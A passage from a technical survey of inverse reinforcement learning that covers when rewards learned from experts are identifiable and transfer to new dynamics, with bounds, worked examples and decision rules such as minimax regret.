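With unlimited data from two experts, all that matters is whether θ₂ is zero. θ₂ is positive exactly when the matrix with blocks I − γP_a and I − γP'_a, stacked over all actions a, has rank 2|S| − 1. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this rank condition is necessary and sufficient for two soft-optimal experts to determine a state-action reward up to a constant. The experts can share the same dynamics if their discount factors differ and the dynamics meet Cao and colleagues' condition for state-only rewards. But the rank is very sensitive to small changes in the matrices, so checking it with estimated transition probabilities can be misleading.

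With limited data, the size of θ₂ matters too. If both experts lose at most ε̂ under the learned reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in every environment with the same states and actions

target regret ≤ ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

In the home-and-office picture, the rewards that fit each expert perfectly form a line, and the two lines cross at the true reward. With imperfect data, each line becomes a tube of radius √(2ε̂/σ), and the learned reward can be anywhere the tubes overlap. This overlap is small if the tubes cross at a right angle, but long and thin if they are almost parallel, so the learned reward can then be far from the true one. The greatest possible distance between them is the radius divided by sin(θ₂/2), and the third step of the previous proof converts this distance into a regret.

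For more than two experts, the same theorem applies to the pair with the largest θ₂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this bound may be loose because it doesn't use what the other experts reveal.

### A reversed reward that almost fits

Their two-state example shows how badly a reward can transfer when the rank condition holds but the angle is tiny. The states are again home and office, and the true reward is 1 at the office and 0 at home, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. In the first source environment, every action leads home with probability 0.75. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that action A at home raises it by a small amount β.

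Reversing the sign of the true reward would make the office worth −1. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so a soft-optimal expert chooses each action half the time under either reward. In the second, with β = 0.01, the expert chooses A at home 49.8 per cent of the time under the true reward and would choose it 50.2 per cent of the time under the reversed reward. It would take roughly 50,000 observed choices to tell the two rewards apart.

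The rank condition holds for every positive β, but at β = 0.01 the second principal angle is only about 0.37 degrees. The reversed reward is 2 units from the true one, ignoring constants, but only 0.013 units from the line of rewards that fit the second expert perfectly. If the other constants stay the same, the two-expert bound is about 42,000 times larger at this angle than at the 82 degrees of the swapped actions.

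The target is the environment where A keeps the agent at home, B moves it to the office and the office is permanent. With the true reward, a soft-optimal agent at home leaves with probability 0.79 at each step. With the reversed reward, the probability is 0.04. Starting from home, the learner loses about 9.63 in discounted reward and entropy bonus. Starting from the office it loses nothing, because it cannot leave. The average loss is 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The formula printed in their paper for the target seems to contain a misprint, since it describes an environment where the loss would be only about 1.1.)

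In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, economists Liu and Lin (2026) reach the same conclusion about rank for firms whose profits depend on what their rivals do. To learn how a rival affects a firm's profits, an analyst has to see the firm respond to different rival policies. If a rival enters a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three settings, that variation can be enough to satisfy a rank condition but provide almost no usable information. In the simplest case, an analyst with a tenth of the variation needs about a hundred times as much data.

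They illustrate this with data on American Airlines and Southwest on 241 US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the observations, so there was little variation to learn from. Among the payoff differences that depended on the rival and passed the rank test, even the easiest to measure had an interval 52.7 units wide on a log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that width would require about 35 times as much information.

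### Very large constants

The two-expert theorem covers every possible target, but its constants are so large that the guarantee is almost useless for deciding how much data to collect. One example has two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, α = 1, an even chance of starting in either state, and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Even if the two shaping lines are perpendicular, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula multiplies ε̂ by about 10¹⁸. To guarantee a regret of 0.01, both experts would have to be within about 10⁻²⁰ of optimal under the learned reward.

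Most of this comes from a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). A soft-optimal expert's probability of taking a bad action falls exponentially with the return lost by taking it, so the data may contain almost no evidence about that action. These probabilities fall much more slowly under a different bonus, the *Tsallis entropy*, which makes the constant smaller. In the same example, the multiplier drops to about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst cases and that they have not shown such large constants to be necessary.

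Their 2024 experiments needed far less data than that, though still a lot. An agent moved around a six-by-six grid, and at each step the wind had a fixed probability of pushing it one extra cell. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. The researchers drew ten random rewards, collected between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories from each expert, and tested the learned rewards in two new environments, one with a constant south wind and one with no wind, where each of the four movement actions had the effect of a different one.

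Stronger winds increased θ₂, brought the learned rewards closer to the true ones and reduced the regret in both targets, especially the one with shifted actions. When the wind was weak, the learned reward depended heavily on the random numbers the algorithm started from, as one would expect if the data leave a long, narrow set of possible rewards. More demonstrations also helped, but the number required was high for a grid with only 36 cells.

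Later theory reduces the amount of data needed for a close fit. The 2024 analysis needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε̂², so reducing ε̂ tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ε̂ falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, so the same reduction takes only about ten times as much data. They also replace the assumption that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. They weight each error in the reward by how much it affects the expert's behaviour, so an error in a state the expert hardly ever reaches counts for little.

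### A bias that more demonstrations cannot remove

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses this faster rate to study a learner that can choose which environments the expert demonstrates in. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's weight or a surface's friction much more cheaply than it can pay a skilled operator for another demonstration. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one environment from a fixed training set and observes m trajectories there.

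Their analysis splits the error in the learned reward into two parts. One part lies in directions that at least one training environment can reveal. The other lies in directions that none of them can, such as shaping that is harmless in all of them. For a target with dynamics P, this gives

target regret ≲ C/(nm) + g(P)B².

The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. C depends on how many directions the training environments reveal, how well they cover the directions that matter in the target, and how much noise random transitions add to the data. It also contains logarithmic factors. The second term is a bias that further demonstrations from the same environments can't reduce. B limits the size of the reward's parameters, and g(P) measures how strongly soft-optimal behaviour in the target responds to directions that no training environment reveals. If that behaviour responds only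 to revealed directions, g(P) is zero and the bias disappears.

The reversed reward illustrates both terms. If the only training environment is the one where actions have no effect, the expert behaves the same whether the office is worth 1 or −1. The loss of 4.81 is then pure bias and would remain however many demonstrations the learner had. Adding the second environment with β = 0.01 removes the bias, because the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant. But the error then shrinks so slowly with more data that a learner with a realistic number of demonstrations, such as a few thousand, may transfer no better than before.

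A mistaken model of the expert adds another bias. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is soft-optimal and that the learner knows the weight of the entropy bonus. Assuming the wrong weight has the same effect as scaling the true reward, and the additional regret grows at most with the square of the relative error.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

To reduce the first term quickly, Villin and colleagues' algorithm looks for the environment that would add the most information about the reward. It estimates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward, and compares this with the information already collected about those changes. An environment scores highly if it is informative about changes for which the data so far are weak. Because this estimate depends on the current reward, the guarantee requires a warm-up in which the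 learner visits all environments in turn. After that, the guaranteed rate does not depend on how many environments are available.

The researchers tested the method on sets of 100 mazes with 49 cells each, in which the expert earned rewards for waiting at any of three goals. Without a warm-up, active selection reached the same regret with 20 trajectories as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked the way to every goal. A demonstration in such a maze is still informative, because a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the cells it can reach.

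Choosing the mazes well seems to require feedback from the expert. A version of the algorithm that fixed the whole sequence of mazes in advance did worse than visiting them in turn.

### Learned rewards against copied policies

In another experiment, Villin and colleagues tested learned rewards on dynamics that the expert had never faced. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, and gave each method 100 expert trajectories of 100 steps. Some methods used a single training environment, and others could use ten. The researchers measured regret in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the worst result. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different rewards and environments.

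They used a search to generate two kinds of training set. For *uniformly diverse* sets, the search was designed to make all pairs of environments equally different. For *arbitrarily diverse* sets, it made some environments much more isolated than others. The table gives the average worst-case regret multiplied by 100.

| What the learner used in the new environment | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
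|---|---|---|
| Reward from actively chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward from active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward from an earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward from ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy from robust imitation across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
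| Reward from GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In both kinds of set, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a policy copied in one environment. This counts against the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. A reward learned from one expert contains sampling errors and shaping from the source environment, and a learner that replans will seek out any state whose reward these inflate. A copied policy may suit the new dynamics poorly, but it does not pursue false rewards. This difference probably explains the result, although the table reports only the worst of 1,000 environments and the average could favour the learned reward.

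GAIL's result fits this explanation, since its reward is only a training signal, and optimising that reward under new dynamics gave by far the highest regret in both columns.

More varied demonstrations reversed the ranking. With actively chosen environments, the learned reward had about 80 per cent less regret than the copied policy in the uniformly diverse sets and 37 per cent less in the arbitrarily diverse ones. But part of this gain comes from the extra environments. Robust imitation, which trains a single policy to cope with varied dynamics and learns no transferable reward, reduced regret in the uniformly diverse sets from 15.05 to 4.91.

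A fairer comparison is between robust imitation and a reward learned from ten environments in turn. The reward had 36 per cent less regret in the uniformly diverse sets and 20 per cent less in the arbitrarily diverse ones, so learning a reward did have an advantage once the demonstrations came from several environments. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, though, the reward learned from all ten environments was only slightly better than the policy copied in one, with a regret of 19.59 against 20.01. In these sets, the choice of environments made more difference than the choice between a reward and a policy.

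The angles between pairs of environments did not predict which kind of set would transfer better. The average second angle, θ₂, was about 33 degrees in the arbitrarily diverse sets and less than 2 degrees in the uniformly diverse ones. By the two-expert theorem, the larger angles should have helped, but every method did better after training on the uniformly diverse sets. A small θ₂ shows only that two environments share an ambiguity, which a third environment may resolve. Transfer from a set of ten depends on which ambiguities all ten share and how much data bear on the rest, and neither can be determined from a single pair.

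## The set of all rewards that fit, and how estimation error reaches the new environment

The guarantees for similar and varied environments assume a soft-optimal expert. If the expert is strictly optimal, many more rewards fit its behavior. Instead of picking one, an algorithm can try to estimate the whole set. The question is then how much errors in the estimated set can mislead a learner in the target environment.

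### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the expert's policy π_E is optimal in the source. Ng and Russell's inequalities define it. For rewards over state-action pairs, they become

A(s,a) = 0 if π_E(a|s) > 0, and A(s,a) ≤ 0 if π_E(a|s) = 0,

where A is the advantage function of π_E under the candidate reward. For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, A is linear in the reward, so these conditions are linear too. It follows that the average of two feasible rewards is also feasible.

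Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, solved the conditions explicitly. A reward is feasible exactly when

r(s,a) = −ζ(s,a)·1[π_E(a|s) = 0] + V(s) − γΣ P(s'|s,a)V(s')

for some function V of the state and some ζ that is never negative. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 for actions the expert never takes and 0 for the rest, so the first term is a penalty on the actions the expert avoids. The other terms are shaping, averaged over the source dynamics, with potential −V. Under this reward, V is the expert's value function and the penalty term is its advantage function.

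An optimal expert's behaviour leaves both V and ζ undetermined, whereas a soft-optimal expert's leaves only V undetermined. In the town with 100 states and three manoeuvres, a driver who always takes the same manoeuvre in a given state leaves 100 free values in V and 200 free penalties in ζ. Together these span all 300 dimensions of the reward, so the demonstrations rule out many rewards without reducing the dimension of the set of rewards that fit.

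A wrong ζ can do harm even when V is right. In the earlier example, L leads to X and is worth 9, while R leads to Y and is worth nothing, so the true penalty on R is 9. A penalty of 1 fits the expert's behaviour equally well, but it gives R a reward of 8. If L reaches X only 80 per cent of the time in the target and otherwise leads to Y, L is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and R is still worth nothing, but the learner chooses R because of the false reward of 8.

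### From estimation error to regret

In practice, an algorithm has to estimate both the expert's policy and the source dynamics. Call the estimates π̂ and P̂. Metelli and colleagues show that for every feasible reward r, the estimated set contains a reward r̂ with

|r − r̂| ≤ ζ·1[π_E(a|s) = 0 and π̂(a|s) > 0] + γ|Σ (P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a))V(s')|

for every state and action. The proof keeps ζ and V and replaces only the policy and the dynamics in the closed form. The first error appears where the algorithm wrongly believes that the expert takes an action, since the penalty on that action then disappears. If the expert is deterministic, one observation per state prevents this. The second error has the same form as the one that new dynamics cause in a shaped reward. Misjudging the source is therefore like moving a correct reward to slightly different dynamics.

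If no entry of the reward is wrong by more than ε_r, no policy's return in the target changes by more than ε_r/(1 − γ'), where γ' is the target's discount factor. The learner may overrate its own policy by that much and underrate the best one by as much again, so

target regret ≤ 2ε_r/(1 − γ').

Suppose the estimated probability of reaching a good street is off by 0.05, and that street is worth 10 more than the alternative. The reward error is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If errors this large occur at every step, always in the worst direction, the regret can reach 9 when γ' = 0.9.

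Metelli and colleagues derive their bound less directly, through the optimal Q-functions, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ'). Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, directly compare the best policy with the learner's policy. They bound the loss by summing, over all state-action pairs, the reward error multiplied by the difference in how often the two policies visit the pair. An error on a street that both policies use equally often therefore adds nothing to the bound.

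### The assumption behind the guarantee

These bounds show only that the estimated set contains a reward close to the true one. The set also contains the all-zero reward and the expert's advantage function, and an algorithm may return either. To exclude bad choices, Metelli and colleagues assume that every reward feasible in the source environment is also feasible in the target, for the policy the expert would follow there. They consider this assumption unavoidable when the only evidence is one optimal policy in one environment.

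The closed form shows that this assumption is restrictive. Setting V to zero leaves a feasible reward that only penalises the actions the expert avoided. If all these penalties are positive, this reward, like the source advantage function, can only reproduce the expert's policy. For a deterministic expert, the assumption can therefore hold only if the source policy is already optimal in the target, in which case copying it would work just as well. If ζ is zero instead, V and −V both give feasible rewards, so the assumption also requires all the source's shaping terms to be harmless in the target, which means all the principal angles are zero.

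The 2021 experiments went beyond this assumption. In a three-by-three grid, an obstacle in the central cell pushed the agent back 80 per cent of the time in the source, and 0, 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the time in the targets. The copied policy did worse the more the target differed from the source, while the learned reward led to an optimal policy every time. But the experiments used state-only rewards, and the algorithm chose the reward that best separated the expert's action from the next best. The theorem doesn't apply when the best policy changes, so these restrictions probably explain the success.

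The amount of data needed is large even under the assumption. The analysis lets the learner query any state and action of the source for a next state and the expert's choice. It also requires a deterministic expert and a target with known dynamics and the same states and actions. Querying all pairs equally often then takes at most about

γ²R_max²|S||A| / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ')²ε²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, to bring the error in the target's optimal Q-function down to ε. Here R_max is the largest reward. For the town with 300 state-action pairs, with both discount factors at 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 240 million. The paper's active algorithm, TRAVEL, saves samples by querying clearly bad actions less often. On a chain of six states with ten actions, it needed less than half as many samples as uniform querying to get close to the optimum, although uniform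 querying did better at first.

### The cost of estimating the whole set

The 2021 guarantee tracks one chosen reward from each set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for more: every reward in either set must have a close match in the other. The largest distance from any reward to its nearest match is the *Hausdorff distance* between the sets. They prove that for tasks of H steps, an algorithm that brings this distance below ε with probability 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

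(H³|S||A|/ε²)(log(1/δ) + |S|)

samples. Uniform querying achieves this up to logarithmic factors. If the dynamics stay the same from step to step, H³ becomes H². For the town with 12-step trips, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem's constants give at least 190,000 samples for the hardest problem of that size, even if the algorithm already knows the driver's policy.

The extra factor of |S| comes from covering the whole set of rewards. For one reward, the algorithm needs only the average of one function V over the next states. For the whole set, V can be any bounded function, so the algorithm has to estimate every next-state distribution in full.

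Restricting rewards to depend only on the state can make the problem worse. Suppose the expert's action leads to X with probability 0.51 and to Y otherwise, while the alternative gives even odds. The expert's choice is then optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y. If the algorithm estimates the probability as 0.49, it will infer that Y is worth at least as much as X. A true reward of 1 for X and −1 for Y is then a distance of 1 from every reward in the estimated set, however small the error that put the estimate below 0.5. An unrestricted reward avoids this because a tiny bonus for the expert's action can compensate for the error. State-only rewards remove averaged shaping, but when actions have nearly identical effects, a small error in the dynamics model can reverse the inferred ranking of the states.

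Few real environments let a learner query any state it chooses. AceIRL, an algorithm by Lindner and colleagues, must reach a state to observe what happens there and what the expert would do. It keeps a confidence interval for the reward of each state-action pair and chooses the exploration policy that should shrink these intervals most, focusing on policies that may still be optimal. In the worst case it needs on the order of H⁵R_max²|S||A|/ε² samples, the same as their bound for uniform querying when the learner can query any state.

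In experiments, having to travel to states, rather than querying them directly, could still greatly increase the number of samples needed. In an environment with four paths of differing reliability, AceIRL needed 10,780 samples to reach a set level of regret, compared with 17,840 for random exploration. A simpler version that headed for the most uncertain states needed 24,180, and the two methods that could query any state needed fewer than 2,000. On a small grid, AceIRL had no advantage over random exploration. The guarantee and the tests also apply only to performance in the source environment. A state that no good source policy visits may be important in the target, and AceIRL is unlikely to explore it much.

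### Scoring one reward at a time

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, argue against trying to estimate the set. It contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them all, and learning it becomes impractical when there are many states. They prove the second point with a one-step task that has two actions. The first action has the same unknown reward θ, between −1 and 1, in every state, and the second always has a reward of 0. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the expert takes the second action in one state and the first in all the others, only θ = 0 fits. To tell these cases apart, an algorithm needs the expert's choice in every state, even though the reward has only one unknown number.

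Membership of the set is also all or nothing. Suppose an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is infeasible, and so is a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, but the first is far closer to explaining the choice. Lazzati and colleagues therefore score each reward by the return that the expert loses under it in the source:

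C(r) = max over π of J(π; r) − J(π_E; r).

The first reward has a loss of 0.01, and the second has a loss of 1. Feasible rewards have a loss of 0. For a soft-optimal expert, the same loss with the entropy bonus included is the ε̂ in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's transfer bounds.

The score is much easier to estimate than the set. The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates the expert's return by averaging the candidate reward over the recorded demonstrations. It also explores the environment once, without any reward, and uses that data to estimate the best possible return for each candidate. An expert's unseen choice in one rare state barely changes an average, so the amount of data no longer has to grow with the number of states. If the dynamics and rewards are both linear in d known features, the algorithm needs on the order of H³d/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² exploration trajectories, ignoring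 logarithmic factors.

A low score is weak evidence that a reward will transfer, though, because the all-zero reward and the source advantage function both score a perfect 0. Scaling down a bad reward also lowers its score, so scores are comparable only between rewards on the same scale.

With a fixed dataset and no exploration, even the score may be impossible to estimate. Suppose every recorded trajectory takes the first of two actions, which leads to a state with no reward. If the untried action leads to the same state, the expert loses nothing by taking the first. If it leads to a state with a reward of 1, the expert loses 1. More recordings of the first action can't show which is true. Lazzati and colleagues instead compute the best and worst scores over all dynamics consistent with the data, here 0 and 1. A wide gap between the two suggests that the data provide little information about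 the reward, which would then be a poor choice for a target environment where the untried action matters.

### Imperfect demonstrators

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known upper limit εₖ on the return that demonstrator k loses by acting suboptimally. Each demonstrator has a feasible set of rewards that respect this limit, and the algorithm keeps only the rewards that are in every set. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it.

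A new demonstrator is sure to shrink the set of rewards that fit if the limit on their loss is below α/N. Here N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new one spends on other pairs. Suppose a total reward of 1 is spread evenly over the N old pairs. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/N, so a tighter limit rules the reward out. The condition is demanding. If earlier drivers covered 200 of the town's 300 pairs and a new driver spends 10 per cent of the time on the other 100, it requires a limit below 0.0005. That is only 15 per cent of the average reward when rewards over all 300 pairs add up to 1.

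Kim and colleagues prove that the intersection can come close to what an optimal expert's demonstrations would give, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. This holds if, under every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's loss would exceed the limit set for them. Each limit must therefore be close to the demonstrator's real loss, but a limit below that loss excludes the true reward. They also construct cases where maximum-entropy IRL and methods based on ranking demonstrators keep a fixed error, while their own error bound can be made as small as we like.

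All the demonstrators act in the same environment, so matching an optimal expert's feasible set still leaves averaged shaping in the reward. But known losses can limit the size of the penalties ζ on suboptimal actions, which optimal behaviour cannot do. A demonstrator's loss is the sum of the penalties on the actions they take, weighted by how often they take them, so an upper limit on the loss also puts an upper limit on those penalties. Lazzati and colleagues' version for suboptimal experts also accepts a lower limit on the loss. If we knew that a driver who starts at A and takes R loses at least 5, we could rule out the false penalty of 1 that misled the learner earlier.

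### Carrying one reward to the target

The other approach is to fix one representative reward from the start. Hao and colleagues do this for a soft-optimal expert, using the anchor action described earlier. The anchor assumption determines the shaping, so the remaining problem is statistical. The reward estimated from source data is imperfect, and the learner must combine it with limited data from the target.

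Their method estimates a table of source values q₁, which should make the *source residual*

b₁ = u + γ₁P₁q₁ − q₁

equal to zero. Here u comes from the expert's policy and the anchor's known reward g, and P₁q₁ is the average value of the anchor action in the next state. The reward of action a is then q₁(s,a) − q₁(s,a†) + g(s), where a† is the anchor. In the target, the soft Q-function q₂ should likewise make

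b₂ = r + γ₂P₂Ω(q₂) − q₂

equal to zero, where Ω turns Q-values into the soft value of a state.

The *modular* estimator solves the first equation, computes the reward and treats it as correct when solving the second. Any error left in q₁ goes straight into the target reward. The *coupled* estimator solves both equations as one optimisation problem. Near the solution, this amounts to replacing b₂ with

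b₂ + M(I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹b₁,

where M subtracts the anchor action's entry from every entry in the same state.

If q₁ is 2 too high for one treatment in one state and correct everywhere else, the reward for that treatment is also 2 too high, which raises b₂ by 2. The source residual for the same entry is −2, because q₁ exceeds the value that satisfies the source equation. The correction adds this −2 to b₂, which removes the error. In general, an error Δ in q₁ changes the reward by MΔ and the source residual by −(I − γ₁P₁)Δ. Multiplying the change in the residual by M(I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹ gives −MΔ, which exactly cancels the change in the reward.

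This cancellation requires the true source dynamics, but an algorithm has only estimates, so errors in the estimated source and target dynamics remain in both methods. Coupling removes only the error from solving the source equation inexactly, as when a neural network fits it imperfectly. A modular method that solved its estimated source equation exactly would not have this error. Hao and colleagues also caution that the coupled problem is larger and won't give better results in every sample. Their general bound on regret shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

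### Better values, almost the same regret

Hao and colleagues tested both methods in the sepsis simulator described earlier. The target differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and entropy bonus weight. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the lowest entropy weight, 0.05, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the target's state values from 83.38 to 6.74, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

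The two measures differ so much because a policy depends only on how the treatments in a state compare. If an estimator overestimates the value of all eight treatments in a state by 9, its squared error is 81, but it still chooses the right treatment and has no regret. Hao and colleagues' breakdown of the error supports this explanation. For the treatments that the learned policy chose, the squared error in Q-values fell from 82.74 to 6.72. The error from choosing different treatments than the optimal policy was only about 0.016 for every method, so the modular method was already choosing well.

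The low entropy weight makes the policy even less sensitive to exact values. At a weight of 0.05, if one treatment's Q-value is 0.25 higher than another's, the policy is about 150 times as likely to choose it. Once the best treatment has a clear lead, correcting its value by several units barely changes the policy.

The figure of 83.38 also weights all 128 states equally, however rarely patients reach them, whereas regret depends mostly on the states a policy visits. When Hao and colleagues weighted the errors in Q-values by how often each state-action pair appeared in the target data, coupling reduced the squared error from 5.41 to 3.17, a fall of 41 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the unweighted state values. A second coupled method, which starts from the modular solution and learns a correction, also had a regret of 0.168, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from something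 all three methods share, such as the limited target data. The more accurate values barely changed which treatments the policy chose, though they would help a hospital predict how patients would fare under the new policy.

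## Choosing a policy when many rewards fit

Even with perfect estimates, many rewards may fit the expert's behaviour, and these rewards can have different optimal policies in the target environment. The learner can follow only one policy, so the designer needs a rule for choosing it.

### Three decision rules

Call the set of fitting rewards F, and write Reg(π, r) for the target regret of a policy π if r were the true reward, that is, its shortfall from the best possible return. The target's dynamics are known here, so the only uncertainty is about r. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they deal with it:

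- **Any fitting reward.** Take some r̂ from F and choose the π for which Reg(π, r̂) = 0.
- **Worst case.** Choose the π that minimises max over r in F of Reg(π, r).
- **Average.** Choose the π that minimises ∫ w(r) Reg(π, r) dr over F, where the *prior* w gives each reward a weight.

Under the average rule, the learner can plan once, using r̄, the weighted average of the rewards in F. Maximising J_T(π; r̄) is equivalent to minimising average regret because return is linear in the reward and the best possible return under each r does not depend on π.

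Suppose a driver in the source environment always prefers a fast, quiet road to a slow, noisy one. The driver may care only about speed or only about quiet, and both explanations fit these choices. In the target environment, no road is both fast and quiet.

| Road in the target | Return if only speed matters | Return if only quiet matters | Worst regret | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
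| Country lane | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Ring road | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

If an algorithm happens to return the speed reward, the learner takes the motorway, which loses 10 if the driver wanted quiet. The worst-case rule picks the ring road, which never loses more than 4. The last column uses a prior of 70 per cent on quiet, perhaps from a survey of other drivers. Under that prior, the average rule picks the country lane.

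If the prior on quiet were between 40 and 60 per cent, the average rule would also pick the ring road. More generally, if the learner may choose at random between policies, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the worst-case policy is one of the best policies on average under the prior that makes the learner's average regret as large as possible.

### Taking any reward that fits

Most popular IRL algorithms use the first rule, according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026). This is risky because F usually contains useless rewards. Kim and colleagues point out that a linear-programming solver may return a constant reward, depending on its objective and how it breaks ties.

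The avoidable loss can be as large as the task allows, even when the dynamics stay the same. Copying an optimal expert in the source environment has zero regret under every reward that fits the expert's behavior. But the all-zero reward also fits, and every policy is optimal for it, so a learner that plans for it may choose a policy that gets zero reward on a task where the expert gets the maximum.

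Defenders of this rule can answer that the problem lies in F. If every reward in F leads to the same policy in the target, all three rules agree and the designer can use the simplest. Restricting F to state-only rewards achieves this when Cao and colleagues' rank condition holds and the expert has no preferences about actions. Otherwise F is large, and the designer has no reason to trust the reward that the solver returned.

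### The worst case as a game

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the unknown reward as an opponent's move. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with weights w that are non-negative and add up to 1. An apprentice chooses a policy, and the opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert:

max over π of min over w of [w·φ(π) − w·φ_E],

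where φ(π) and φ_E list the discounted feature totals of the apprentice and the expert. The value of this game is never negative. If the opponent had to reveal w first, the apprentice could reply with the optimal policy for w, which does at least as well as the expert, and by the minimax theorem the order of play makes no difference.

In each round, the algorithm plans a policy for the current reward weights, compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's, and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy does worst relative to the expert. It then returns a random mixture of the policies it has found. The number of rounds it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

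In a driving simulator, the apprentice outperformed two bad experts. The first expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The apprentice drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second, while an older algorithm that matches the expert's feature totals also had 1.1. The second expert drove slowly, aimed at other cars and left the road. From these demonstrations, the apprentice learned to drive at medium speed with no collisions. The apprentice improved on the experts because the designer already knew that speed is good and collisions are bad. If the designer is unsure whether features are good or bad and includes each one together with its negative, the value of the game is zero and the apprentice can only match the expert.

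In Syed and Schapire's setting, the expert and apprentice act in the same environment. Under new dynamics, the expert's old score is a poor benchmark because a closed road may put it out of reach or a new bridge may make it far too easy to beat. The score of the best policy in the target environment is a better benchmark, and using it gives the worst-case rule above, known as *minimax regret*.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, developed that rule for a different purpose, to spare users from specifying every entry of a reward function. The user gives rough upper and lower bounds on the rewards, and the program finds the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. It then asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular reward is at least 5, to reduce that regret. They note that observed behaviour could also supply constraints.

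In their robustness paper, Lazzati and Metelli extend the idea to any kind of evidence about a reward and any use of that reward, including planning under new dynamics. They call the lowest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use. In the road example, it is 4. A designer can compute this number before deployment to help decide whether to collect more demonstrations.

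The number also improves on the all-or-nothing test of Skalse and colleagues, which a dataset fails if any two fitting rewards have different optimal policies. Suppose one fitting reward gives three actions 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The data fail the test, but the first action loses at most 0.1 under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing the first two actions with equal probability, which is a mistake here because it loses 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture chooses the second action with probability 1/11 and lowers the worst loss from 0.1 to about 0.09.

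A designer who must supply a reward instead of a policy may do best with a reward that does not fit the expert. If the only candidates are speed alone and quiet alone, a planner given either one will not take the ring road, but it will if given a made-up reward of 1 for the ring road and 0 for the other routes.

### Worst-case return

An older way of being cautious is to maximise the worst-case return,

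max over π of min over r in F of J_T(π; r).

This *maximin* rule scores a policy by its lowest return, even if no other policy could have done better under the same reward. Syed and Schapire use it when there is no expert to observe. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalises a policy only where some alternative beats it.

Suppose two rewards fit the data. Under the first, a tunnel returns 0 and a bridge returns 1. Under the second, the tunnel returns 10 and the bridge returns 2. Maximin picks the bridge because its lowest return is 1, while the tunnel's is 0, but this choice gives up 8 if the second reward is true. Minimax regret takes the tunnel with probability 8/9, so its expected return is at most about 0.89 below that of the best choice under either reward.

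Maximin has a worse defect when rewards are learned from demonstrations, because its choice can change when we add a constant to one of the rewards. In a task that never ends, such a constant does not affect the expert's behaviour, so demonstrations cannot determine it. For example, we can subtract 11 from both returns under the second reward. The tunnel then returns −1 and the bridge −9, and maximin switches to the tunnel, although the driver's preferences have not changed. Regret compares policies under the same reward, so the constant cancels.

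### Bounding the set

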